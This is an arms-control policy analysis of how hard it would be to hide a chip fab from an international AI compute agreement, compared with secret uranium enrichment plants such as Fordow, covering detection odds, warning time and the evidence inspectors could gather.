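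A fab's specialists may be more revealing than its headcount. A pilot line needs experts in lithography, etching, deposition, measurement and yield, and nearly all of them would have to come from legal fabs, where colleagues would notice them leaving. A sudden gap in the papers, patents and job moves of a country's lithography experts could also be a clue, though a weak one if the government already kept most of its chip industry secret. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov spotted a similar gap in 1942, when he noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

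Construction crews and suppliers would also know something about the fab, but many of them, and many of the staff, would not realise they were seeing a violation. A technician who loads wafers into an etching machine knows that the plant makes chips, but may not know that the government has failed to declare it. A public list of declared fabs would make the violation much easier to recognise.

Several much larger programmes stayed secret for years:

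- The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The public and the enemy did not learn of its success until August 1945, but Soviet spies had been passing on its secrets for years.
- Nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The public heard little about it until 1974, although the Soviet Union had an informant there too.
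- The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in violation of a 1972 treaty. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. Western governments had suspicions but did not understand its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The two wartime programmes stayed secret from the public but not from a determined foreign intelligence service, the opponent a secret fab would face. The Soviet biological programme is the more worrying precedent because it violated a treaty, employed a large, specialised workforce under plausible civilian cover, and lasted about fifteen years before one person exposed it. The Soviet centrifuge plants stayed hidden for more than twice as long.

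China today is less closed than the Soviet Union was. Its engineers travel, change employers and have worked for foreign companies, and people with inside knowledge have talked to journalists about both the Guanlan fabs and a secret project to build an EUV scanner in Shenzhen. But revealing a treaty violation may be riskier, and the government might guard that secret much more closely.

An agreement could include measures to encourage staff to talk. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews as ways to check large-scale AI development, partly because they need no new technology, but consider the effectiveness of both unclear. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and that of an interview depends on how well they can lie. Inspectors could ask staff at declared fabs where former colleagues had gone, but they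 could not interview the staff of a fab they didn't know about.

Analysts also have to believe the informant. In the 1970s, they did not believe one who reported China's centrifuges. A single leak about a fab would be easier to check if it included an address.

### The plants nobody has found

All of these cases have one thing in common: someone eventually found the plant. The success rate that matters for an agreement is

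detection rate = plants found / (plants found + plants not found)

and nobody knows the last number. A list of exposed plants could come from a world in which intelligence agencies find nearly everything or from one in which they find only the careless. The exposed programmes also tend to belong to states that bought from leaky networks, had active opposition groups abroad or lost wars. A state that avoided all three might never appear on the list.

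Such lists have been badly incomplete before. One drawn up in 1985 would have left out the Soviet centrifuge plants.

The public record can also make detection look worse than it is. Governments keep some discoveries secret because an announcement could expose a source or start a crisis. American intelligence probably knew about Kangson and Fordow well before the public did. Intelligence agencies may have found other plants that nobody has disclosed.

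If the exile group and American intelligence found Natanz independently, which is disputed, that would be a small sign that such plants are hard to hide. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They survey an area twice and count the animals that turn up both times. A large overlap suggests that few have escaped notice. The overlap on Natanz means nothing if one group got the information from the other, and a single plant could never support a reliable estimate anyway.

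The record for fabs is even less informative. No agreement has ever required states to declare their fabs, so states have had little reason to build a completely secret one. Nobody has publicly exposed such a fab, but that could be because secret fabs are impractical, well hidden or not yet worth building.

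## How long detection has before a hidden plant matters

Finding a hidden plant is useful only if other governments still have time to act. Warning time is the interval between when a plant is detected and when it first produces militarily or strategically meaningful output. A plant that takes five years to build and start up gives other governments more time than one that takes two, if someone finds it early.

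Detection can take years and still come before a violation matters. Baker's example is the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. About five years after Russia began developing a banned missile, the United States accused it of breaking the treaty. Russia needed about two more years to finish testing the missile, and five years after the accusation it had reportedly deployed fewer than 100. Baker concludes that the United States probably discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial advantage.

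### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. In its current safeguards glossary, it puts this "conversion time" at 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for its pure compounds, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. The IAEA assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

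An earlier edition of the glossary, from 2001, turns conversion times into deadlines, which the IAEA calls timeliness detection goals. Inspectors should detect a sudden diversion within:

- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor
- three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel
- one year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

The agency could allow itself more time in a state where it had concluded there were no undeclared nuclear activities. Baker cites critics who consider the deadlines outdated because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those in use when the agency set the deadlines.

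The deadlines cover material inspectors already know about. They don't help with a secret plant, because inspectors can't schedule visits to a place they haven't found. The only useful guide to how much time they have to find one is how long such plants take to build.

### From construction to enriched uranium at Fordow

Fordow is the best-documented example of a secret enrichment plant, although even its starting date is in dispute.

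| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Satellite images show construction at the site |
| 2006 | Construction resumes |
| Second half of 2007 | Construction of the enrichment plant starts, according to Iran |
| 21 September 2009 | Iran tells the IAEA about the plant |
| 26–27 October 2009 | Inspectors visit and find no centrifuges |
| August 2011 | Iran says it is moving centrifuges in from Natanz |
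| December 2011 | Enrichment starts, by public accounts |
| November 2012 | The IAEA reports 2,784 centrifuges installed, of which 696 are enriching |

Most of the early dates for Fordow come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Several governments told the agency that design work had begun in 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New satellite image further narrows Fordow construction start date* puts the start of construction between June 2006 and June 2007, and suggests that Iran might have taken over an existing military tunnel. If it did, the digging of 2002–2004 gave no warning of an enrichment plant, because nobody had yet decided to put one there. The institute later used documents from Iran's nuclear archive to argue for the earlier date.

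When inspectors arrived in October 2009, Iran had installed the centrifuge mountings, pipes and electrical cables but had not connected them. The plant started enriching a little over two years later. The exposure probably caused some of that delay. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Implications for Iran's Ability to Produce Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons* judged that Iran could begin installing centrifuges at any time and start part of the plant in 2010. Instead, Iran cut its planned production cascades from 16 to 12 and set aside the other four for research (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010).

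Fordow would have needed about two years to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent at Natanz, it would have needed 900 to 1,000 kg of that uranium and roughly 1,300 to 1,500 separative work units, which would have taken six or seven months with all 3,000 centrifuges running. By the end of October 2009, Natanz had produced 1,763 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride, which contains about 1,200 kg of uranium, so Iran already had enough feed material for one bomb.

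Iran would have had to divert that material from under IAEA seals and cameras. An inspector who kept to the one-year deadline for low-enriched uranium might not have discovered the diversion until Fordow had finished enriching it. But the agency had made 31 unannounced inspections at Natanz since March 2007, about one a month, so it would probably have noticed sooner.

If nobody had found Fordow, it might have started in 2010 and produced its first significant quantity between late 2010 and 2012. The September 2009 announcement would therefore have given one to three years of warning. Intelligence agencies had more, because they had already watched the site for several years. But full output could have taken longer than these dates suggest. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities* reported that three-quarters of the installed centrifuges were still not enriching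 a year after enrichment began.

A state can build an enrichment plant faster than Iran built Fordow. North Korea showed visitors its hall at Yongbyon 19 months after expelling the inspectors, and by public accounts its officials claimed a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. At that rate, the hall could make one significant quantity from natural uranium in less than eight months, which would be a little over two years after work began. North Korea had probably practised at another plant, and a state without that practice would need longer.

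### From construction to working chips

TSMC built the first phase of its main 5 nm site, Fab 18, in a little over two years. By public accounts, it broke ground in January 2018 and began mass production in the second quarter of 2020. Few companies could match this, because TSMC had experienced engineers, suppliers who gave it priority, and a process it had already developed elsewhere. Its next-generation 1.4 nm fab in central Taiwan is on a slightly slower schedule. By public accounts, work began in late 2025, and TrendForce reports that TSMC aims for mass production in the second half of 2028.

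Even TSMC was slower in an unfamiliar place. It began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023, it postponed the start to 2025, saying it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment, but it began volume production in late 2024. The fab uses a 4 nm process that TSMC was already running in Taiwan. Samsung has struggled with the process itself. TrendForce, citing the Korean press, reports that Samsung has postponed mass production at 1.4 nm from 2027 to 2029 to concentrate on raising its 2 nm yield, which had reached 55 to 60 per cent.

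Rapidus is a better guide to what a newcomer can do. In 2022 it was a new company without a fab. It originally planned to open a pilot line in April 2025 and begin mass production of 2 nm chips in 2027, according to the schedule published by the Government of Japan (2024). Construction began in September 2023. The pilot line opened on time, and in July 2025 a prototype with 2 nm transistors performed electrically as expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

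Rapidus had a prototype packaging line fully operating by April 2026, and the Japanese government had committed about ¥2.4 trillion, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). The company plans to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, a little over four years after construction began, if nothing goes wrong. It would start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 a month one year later, DIGITIMES reports. Rapidus still has no customer committed to buying in volume.

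Rapidus has advantages that a secret fab would lack. IBM supplied the basic 2 nm technology, and toolmakers could send as many engineers as the company wanted. But a pilot line that made 5 nm chips with a mediocre yield would be enough for a secret fab, while Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips. Rapidus opened its own pilot line only 19 months after construction began. That line had made working transistors by 2025, but making a large AI processor with billions of them is much harder.

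Yield improves slowly partly because each wafer takes so long to make. A common rule of thumb is

production time = number of masks × days per mask

An advanced chip might need 80 masks, and a wafer typically takes one to one and a half days to get through the steps for each, or 80 to 120 days in total. Engineers who change an early step may wait about three months to learn whether the finished chips are better. They can test some steps separately and run several experiments at once, but they get only three or four complete rounds a year. Wafers can move faster through a nearly empty line because they don't have to queue, but they lose that advantage when a machine breaks down.

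Rapidus is trying to speed up this learning by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which gives its engineers more data. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that this approach could make production slower and more expensive.

The table combines these stages for a secret pilot fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month. The ranges are rough estimates that assume the state already has the machines or can get them. Developing its own EUV scanner would add years.

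| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Building the fab and its utilities | 18–24 |
| Installing and adjusting the machines | 6–12 |
| Getting the process to produce working chips | 6–18 |
| Completing the first production wafers | 3–4 |
| Making 100,000 good chips | 2–14 |
| Packaging, testing and assembling a cluster | 3–8 |
| **Total** | **38–80** |

The state could overlap some of these stages. It could package the first chips while still making the rest, and build the data centre while building the fab. Data centres can be set up quickly. xAI said it installed its first 100,000 Nvidia processors in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory building, but that was an open project with finished servers from experienced suppliers.

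A secret fab would therefore take about three to seven years to produce enough chips for a useful cluster, while an enrichment plant would take two to six to produce enough uranium for one bomb. These ranges overlap more than one would expect from claims about how hard chipmaking is. Fordow was slow partly because Iran built it inside a mountain, whereas the table assumes a fab on the surface.

### What the first output is worth

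One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium can help a state deter an attack, even if the state isn't certain its first bomb will work, because an enemy can't rule out that it will. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the state could close the plant after making enough for a few bombs and store the uranium in a small vault.

Chips become valuable only in large numbers and after months of use. Suppose a fab produces n chips a month and each goes to work as soon as it is ready. The chips made first have been running longest, so the total computation after t months is

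total operations = ½ × n × t² × operations per chip per month

At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 10²¹ operations a month. The pilot fab would make 7,000 chips a month if only seven chips on each wafer worked, or 50,000 at a good yield. Its chips would pass the loosest proposed treaty limit on a training run, 10²⁷ operations, after about 17 months of production at the poor yield or 6 months at the good one. These months would be in addition to the time needed to build the fab. Either fab would make enough chips in its first month to pass the strictest limit, 10²⁴ operations, so production would add almost no warning time.

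The chips need power, which gives outsiders another chance to find the programme before it has finished. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide it. In the test they rely on, a computer program that classified buildings in satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. They do not rule out that a state could, with effort, hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. A state could divide 100,000 chips among a hundred such sites, but communication between them would slow training and more people would know the secret.

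Chips also wear out, and even those that still work use more electricity for each calculation than newer designs. A secret stock therefore stops growing when losses catch up with production:

largest stock = chips made per year × average working life in years

If chips last five years, the pilot fab could maintain a stock of 420,000 at the poor yield or 3 million at the good one. How much that stock matters depends on the chips everyone else has. If other countries keep improving theirs, a fab that took six years to reach 5 nm will produce processors that are already far behind. Under an agreement that stopped such improvements, the same processors would stay competitive for longer. Better algorithms would make even old chips more useful.

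Baker suggests that an agreement could require a state to store retired chips for a set period before destroying them. By then, any chips the state secretly took from the destruction plant would be too obsolete to be worth having.

### The chance of finding a plant in time

Let h be the chance that someone finds a hidden plant in any one year, if nobody has found it before. If h stays the same every year, then

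chance of detection within T years = 1 − (1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance h | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | over 99% |

Nobody knows the real value of h for either kind of plant, but the table shows why construction time matters. If h is 30 per cent a year, a plant that takes two years to build has about an even chance of staying secret until it is finished, whereas one that takes five has about one chance in six.

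Governments also need time to confirm what they have found and decide what to do. If that takes two years, they have to find a five-year project within its first three years, which lowers their chance from 83 per cent to 66. For an enrichment plant that takes two and a half years, they have only the first six months, and their chance is 16 per cent. The long watch on Fordow shows that such a delay is realistic.

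The yearly chance of detection, h, changes over the course of a project. For a fab, it is probably highest during construction and installation, when satellites can see the foundations, toolmakers are shipping machines, and builders and fitters come and go. Once the fab is running, staff can still talk and deliveries continue, but there are fewer new clues. If h is 30 per cent in each of the two building years and 10 per cent in each of the next three, the chance of detection over five years is 64 per cent, compared with 83 per cent if h stays at 30 per cent throughout. The yearly chance for a centrifuge plant probably falls even further once it is running, because it needs so few deliveries. For either plant, using an existing building would remove much of the risk of discovery during construction.

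The yearly chance of detection may also be low when an agreement has just started and inspectors are still learning where to look. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could allow for this by declaring their data centres in stages. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the rules in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, while intelligence services searched harder for the smaller ones. A fab under construction then might get through its most visible stage before the search for fabs was well organised.

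A constant h is also misleading because some plants are better hidden than others, and the badly hidden ones tend to be found first. Suppose half of all secret fabs have a 50 per cent chance of discovery each year and half have a 10 per cent chance, so that the average in the first year is 30 per cent. After three years, only one in eight of the badly hidden fabs is still secret, compared with almost three-quarters of the well-hidden ones. A fab that is still secret by then is therefore probably well hidden, and the average chance of finding it in the fourth year is only 16 per cent. Over five years, searchers would find 69 per cent of the fabs, whereas a constant h of 30 per cent would imply 83 per cent.

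Years without a discovery are also evidence that there is no hidden plant. If inspectors at first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a state had a secret fab, five years of unsuccessful searching at these rates should reduce that to about 3 per cent. But if a fab had escaped the search, it would be unusually hard to find.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) has a more elaborate formula for secret nuclear programmes over a period T:

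R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) [1 − Pr(D_t)] dt

Here λ(t) is the rate at which states attempt to make weapons material in secret, and Pr(D_t) is the chance of detecting an attempt at time t. The formula sensibly allows this chance to change over time. R(T) is the expected number of undetected attempts, which can be greater than one, so the paper is wrong to call it a probability. More seriously, the paper bases its detection chance on the IAEA's 90 per cent target for detecting diverted material and infers that inspectors would miss only about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment. That target applies to material the agency is already measuring, so it is of very little use for estimating the chance of finding plants the agency doesn't know exist.

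### Fabs that already exist

All of these estimates assume that the search starts when construction does. A state that finishes its fab before the agreement takes effect avoids most of that risk. Building the fab breaks no rule, and the state can buy the machines openly. It first violates the agreement when it leaves the fab off its declaration, and by then it only has to hide a running plant. If the chance of detection were 10 per cent a year, the chance of finding the fab in the next two years would be 19 per cent, and the fab could be making chips throughout.

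Inspectors could recover some of the lost warning time by examining old images and records. Several years after work began at Fordow, the IAEA used commercial satellite images to date it, and toolmakers keep records of where they delivered their machines. Negotiators could require states to account for every cleanroom and major chipmaking machine acquired in the previous ten years. Scher and Thiergart propose locating AI chips at an initial date and monitoring them from then on. Fabs would need the same kind of starting inventory. Inspectors could probably compile one for EUV scanners, but it would be much harder for older machines, many of which have changed hands.

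The wording of the agreement also affects when the warning time starts. The IAEA's current rule requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. Iran accepted this rule in 2003 but stopped applying it in March 2007, though the agency considers that Iran was still bound by it. The older rule, by public accounts, required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could legally finish nearly all of an enrichment plant before telling anyone. An AI agreement that required states to declare fabs only before production would lose years of warning. If it required a declaration at the decision to build, an undeclared fab would be a violation from the start of construction.

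A state could also build a fab openly and use it to break the agreement later. Iran's Fordow plant shows how quickly this can happen. The 2015 nuclear deal prohibited enrichment there for 15 years, but 1,044 centrifuges stayed in the plant. According to Iran Watch, Iran began enriching there again in November 2019 and reportedly reached 20 per cent in January 2021. Inspectors were visiting the plant, so other governments knew almost immediately, but they had little time to respond because the tunnels and halls were already built.

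A declared fab would need only a new set of masks to switch from phone processors to AI chips on the same process, because it would already have a working line and a good yield. Inspectors would need deadlines like those the IAEA uses for nuclear material. The table gives rough conversion times for chips, assuming the state has already prepared a data centre and stored enough high-bandwidth memory.

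| What the state diverts | Time until the chips are running |
|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | days to weeks |
| Processors that still need packaging | 1–3 months |
| Blank wafers put into a declared fab | 4–7 months |

Annual inspections would be too infrequent, since a state could start a secret batch the day after inspectors left and have the chips running before the next visit. Monthly visits would catch most batches while they were still in the fab. To catch finished chips in time, inspectors would need to be on site permanently or have cameras at every exit.

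## What finding a plant would prove

A government that finds a hidden plant in time still has to convince other governments that the plant breaks an agreement. The existence of an undeclared enrichment plant is strong evidence of a violation, but an undeclared fab is much weaker evidence because nearly everything fabs make is legal.

### Why an undeclared enrichment plant is hard to explain away

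Enriched uranium has few uses apart from power-reactor fuel and bombs. Research and naval reactors also use some, but a state has little reason to keep a research reactor's fuel supply secret.

States also have a legal duty to report. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2021). Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974. Once inspectors are inside a plant that has run, they can also analyze dust particles to measure how far it has enriched uranium.

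The discovery of Fordow proved that Iran had hidden an enrichment plant, but not what Iran meant to do with it. Iran acknowledged that the plant was for enrichment and told the IAEA that it would keep enrichment going if Natanz, which was under threat of military attack, were bombed. Israel did bomb Natanz in 2025, so the explanation was not absurd. But the IAEA still had questions at the time about Fordow's purpose, and asked to see the original drawings and meet the project manager.

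### Iran's argument over Code 3.1

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the plant "perfectly legal". His case depended on Code 3.1, the rule on when a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant. The rule is in the Subsidiary Arrangements rather than in Iran's safeguards agreement. The Subsidiary Arrangements are a more detailed document that the agency and the state agree on.

The old rule required only 180 days' notice before nuclear material arrived at a plant. The IAEA changed it in the early 1990s to require notice when a country decided to build, because 180 days gave inspectors too little time to prepare, as Acton explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009). Iran accepted the new rule but returned to the old one in March 2007, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change.

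Under the old rule, Iran had reported Fordow early, because it did not plan to start running the plant until 2011.

The IAEA replied that neither side could change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending them. The modified rule therefore still applied to Iran. Even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it claimed, it declared the plant about two years late. Acton adds that Iran's parliament had never ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran had accepted other changes without a parliamentary vote, including extra safeguards as Natanz grew.

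If Iran started building the plant before March 2007, it broke the rule even under its own interpretation. American officials said it had. Common Dreams' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) argues that a US intelligence estimate from November 2007 contradicts their claim. Satellite images do not show when work on the plant began, because the early construction may have been for a military tunnel.

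The agency's lawyer was cautious about how serious such a breach was. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) dates from six months before Fordow became public and concerns two other Iranian projects, a research reactor and a planned power plant. It concludes that Iran was violating the Subsidiary Arrangements, but that it was "difficult to conclude" that following the old 180-day rule in itself breached the safeguards agreement. The agreement requires only that information be provided "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the agency had accepted the 180-day rule as adequate for about 22 years.

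Other governments could rely on more than Code 3.1. The UN Security Council had already ordered Iran to suspend all work related to enrichment. In a resolution published by the United Nations (2009), the IAEA's governing board treated the construction of Fordow as a breach of both that order and the duty to report. The Security Council later ordered Iran to apply the modified Code 3.1, according to the IAEA (2010).

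Lawyers argued about how much notice Iran owed, but everyone agreed that Fordow was an enrichment plant. If a fab were discovered, governments could easily disagree about what it was for.

### What the discovery of a fab leaves open

A fab might make processors for phones, cars, network equipment or missiles. Anyone who accuses a state of making AI chips in secret has to show what the fab makes and, depending on the agreement, for whom and in what quantity. Barnett and colleagues give two examples of rules that inspectors might check: a maximum number of chips, and a list of authorised designs. By counting wafers, inspectors could discover that a fab had exceeded the maximum, but not that it had made an unauthorised design.

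Evidence gathered from a distance helps little with any of this. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that satellites and spies can show the broad shape of another state's investment in computing but do not reliably reveal what its computers are doing. Outsiders looking at a fab have much the same problem.

Inspectors would have to combine several clues, each of which changes the odds of guilt:

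new odds = old odds × (share of guilty plants with the clue / share of innocent plants with it)

Suppose that one in 100 newly found chip plants makes banned AI chips, and that 90 per cent of those plants have advanced DUV scanners, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Finding such scanners at a plant raises the chance that it makes banned chips from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Suppose inspectors then find masks for a chip as large as an H100, which 90 per cent of the plants making banned chips and 5 per cent of the others would have. The chance rises to about 62 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, but the example shows that a fab can look suspicious and still quite easily be making only legal chips.

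The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | What the fab makes | For whom | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of machines | the most advanced process it could run | no | an upper limit |
| Mask sets | the designs it can print | sometimes, from the design | no |
| Wafer records | the product in each batch | the customer named on the order | yes, if the records are honest |
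| Finished chips | the design and the process | no, unless found in someone's product | rarely |

**Machines.** An EUV scanner is strong evidence of a leading-edge process. A DUV scanner is much weaker evidence, because the same machine can print 28 nm or 7 nm chips. Some other tools are also revealing. SemiAnalysis describes an etching chamber that is essential for the newest 2 nm transistors, for example. The number of scanners also limits output:

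most wafers a month = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours / exposures per wafer

Two scanners that each expose 200 wafers an hour for 500 hours a month could process at most 5,000 wafers a month if each wafer needed 40 exposures. The fab's actual output could be far lower.

An inspector might be able to learn something about a chip by counting how many copies of it are on a mask, and a fab might allow this even if it refused to show the design. A scanner can print an area of about 860 square millimetres in one exposure. An H100 nearly fills that area, so its mask would hold one copy, while a mask for a phone processor of about 100 square millimetres would hold several. But some server and network processors are also very large, and a designer could split an AI processor into smaller pieces, so someone would have to examine the pattern to be certain.

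Secretly changing a mask would be hard at a commercial chip company. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. A state that ran its own fab could presumably design a shorter approval process.

**Wafer records.** Fabs move wafers in batches of up to 25, and their software records which machine worked on each batch, when, and with what settings. The 2,000 wafers needed for 100,000 H100-size chips would fill 80 batches. The state could easily delete those batches from one database, but it would also have to change the machines' own logs, the measurements taken during production and the records of materials purchased. Inspectors who arrived unannounced and copied several of these records at once would have a good chance of finding a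 mismatch.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) say in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single method is enough. They focus more on attacks on chips during design and manufacture, such as hidden changes to a circuit, than on secret production, but their remedies would be useful for both. They suggest checks by neutral outside bodies, ways to share data without revealing trade secrets, and the strictest checks for the most important chips.

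### What a teardown of one phone revealed

In August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without explaining how it had obtained the processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, bought one of the phones and examined the processor. Analysts who do this work remove the packaging, strip or slice through the layers, photograph them under an electron microscope, and measure the spacing of the transistors and wires. By public accounts, TechInsights found features smaller than those of a 14 nm process but larger than those of a 5 nm one, and concluded that SMIC had made the chip on its second-generation 7 nm process.

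This was very good evidence about the process. SMIC could hardly deny that it could make a 7 nm chip when anyone could buy one in a shop. A chipmaker also can't fake the spacing of the wires to make its process look more advanced than it is.

The chip revealed almost nothing about how many SMIC had made. It would have looked the same whether there were ten thousand or ten million, and whether 20 or 80 per cent of the chips on each wafer worked. More than a year later, SemiAnalysis could report only rumours that SMIC's yields were poor, especially for large chips. The teardown also could not show how much of SMIC's capacity was available for AI processors.

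A larger sample might help with volume if the chips carried serial numbers. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If the numbers run in order from 1, and the highest of k samples is m, a good estimate of the total is

total = m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

Many chips store their production batch number. If ten chips came from randomly chosen batches and the highest batch number was 400, the estimated total would be 439 batches, or about 550,000 chips at 25 wafers a batch and 50 good chips a wafer. A manufacturer that expected someone to make this estimate could scramble the numbers.

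A teardown can also correct a false alarm. In late 2023, Huawei released a laptop with a 5 nm processor, which some observers took as another advance by SMIC. TechInsights reportedly found that TSMC had made the chip around 2020, before American restrictions cut Huawei off. Huawei had been using up old stock. Inspectors who found advanced chips in a country would have to work out when and where the chips were made before concluding that the country had a secret fab.

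### Under-reported output

A state can also cheat inside a known fab. Declared enrichment plants are a useful comparison because inspectors have long experience checking their accounts.

At Natanz, the IAEA measured 10,412 kg of uranium hexafluoride going into the cascades between November 2008 and October 2009. Operators took out 814 kg of enriched product and 9,080 kg of waste and other material. The remaining 518 kg, or 5 per cent, was not accounted for in the cylinders. The agency attributed the difference mainly to gas held in the plant's cold traps, which freeze gas out of the pipes, and judged this consistent with the plant's design.

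In the worst case, all 518 kg would have been enriched to 3.5 per cent and Iran would have taken it, gaining about 350 kg of uranium. Fordow would have needed 900 to 1,000 kg of uranium at that enrichment to make one significant quantity.

A 5 per cent gap at a fab would be much more serious. In a commercial phase that starts 20,000 wafers a month, it would leave 12,000 wafers a year unaccounted for, enough for 600,000 H100-size chips at 50 good chips per wafer. Inspectors would need far more exact accounts than they had at Natanz. They could probably get them, because wafers are solid objects that can be numbered and counted, while gas sticks to pipes and collects in traps.

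Inspectors also have an easier job at enrichment plants because misuse often leaves physical evidence. In 2009, particles from Natanz showed enrichment of up to 4.4 per cent, within the declared limit of 5 per cent. If Iran had gone far above the limit, later samples could have shown it. A fab that made AI chips for a month and then went back to phone processors would leave no such trace, so once the wafers and masks were gone, inspectors would have only the records.

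### Undeclared machines and connected buildings

A declared fab could contain machines that its owner has not reported, or share machines with a neighbour. The overhead track between SMIC's two buildings shows how sharing might work. According to SemiAnalysis, one building makes advanced chips and is on the US Entity List, while the other, which SMIC claims makes only older chips, can import many advanced tools. A wafer from the restricted building could cross the track, go through a few steps on a newly imported machine, and return. SemiAnalysis clearly believes that the buildings share tools, but it offers the track as grounds for suspicion and does not document any wafer being processed in both.

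It also notes that a company can have a tool delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab. How American export rules apply to a machine depends on which building uses it, and officials rarely see inside. An arms-control agreement could avoid this problem by treating connected buildings as one site and requiring states to report every move of a major machine. An unreported move would then be a breach even if nobody could show what the machine had been used for.

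Nuclear safeguards already work like this. Iran told the agency about the new connection between its cascades at Fordow only after inspectors had found it, as Johnston reports in *Iran has made 'substantial change' at nuclear site, says UN* (2023). The agency could object to the undeclared connection without proving that Iran had used it to make more highly enriched uranium. A fab changes its machines and settings far more often than an enrichment plant changes its pipes, so a rule requiring notice of every change would overwhelm the inspectors. The rule would have to cover only major machines, such as scanners.

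### Customers under false names

TSMC's production of chips for Huawei is the clearest case of a known fab serving a hidden customer. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. SemiAnalysis names Sophgo, a chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-hardware company Bitmain, as one of the routes, and blames TSMC for vetting its customers poorly. Sophgo reportedly denied any business with Huawei.

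The size of the order is uncertain. CSIS describes the figure of 2 million chips as an allegation. At 50 good chips per wafer, that many would take 40,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis wrote of "thousands" of wafers in October 2024, which would mean a few hundred thousand chips, but the case had only just become public, so the higher figure may reflect later information. Even 40,000 wafers would be only about a day's output across all of TSMC's fabs, so the order would not have stood out by its size.

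The fab, the process and the number of wafers were not secret. TSMC also had the masks, so it could see that it was making large processors, but it apparently did not know who would end up with them. By public accounts, the deception came to light in 2024 when TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC then informed the US government and stopped supplying the customer. The order records had concealed the recipient, and TechInsights could identify it only because it got hold of a finished product.

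Ordering chips under a false name would be less useful if inspectors tracked every chip from the fab to a declared data centre. They would have to track chips through the packaging companies too, since a processor may pass through several firms before it becomes a working AI chip.

Safeguards on uranium follow the material. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA replied the same day that Iran still had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded plant (IAEA, 2025).

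If a company breaks the rules, other states will want to know whether its government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they find. A government that reports a violation is probably not behind it, while one that should have noticed the violation but failed to report it may be. The same test could apply to fabs, though a government could report a minor offender to protect a larger one.

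### Requiring states to declare every fab

If an agreement required states to declare every fab above some threshold, finding an undeclared one would be much better evidence of a violation. Inspectors would not have to prove that the fab made AI chips, because hiding it would itself break the agreement. The dispute over Fordow suggests that this duty belongs in the agreement's main text, so that a government could not claim that its parliament had approved the treaty but not the details.

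The deadline should also depend on something outsiders can observe. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state must report a plant once it decides to build it, but people argued for years about when Iran decided to build Fordow without settling the question. The first foundation work or the first order for a major machine would be easier to date.

The threshold is harder to choose. Basing it on output would be a mistake. Exempting fabs that start 1,000 wafers a month or fewer, for example, would exempt the pilot line described earlier, which could make 600,000 large chips a year.

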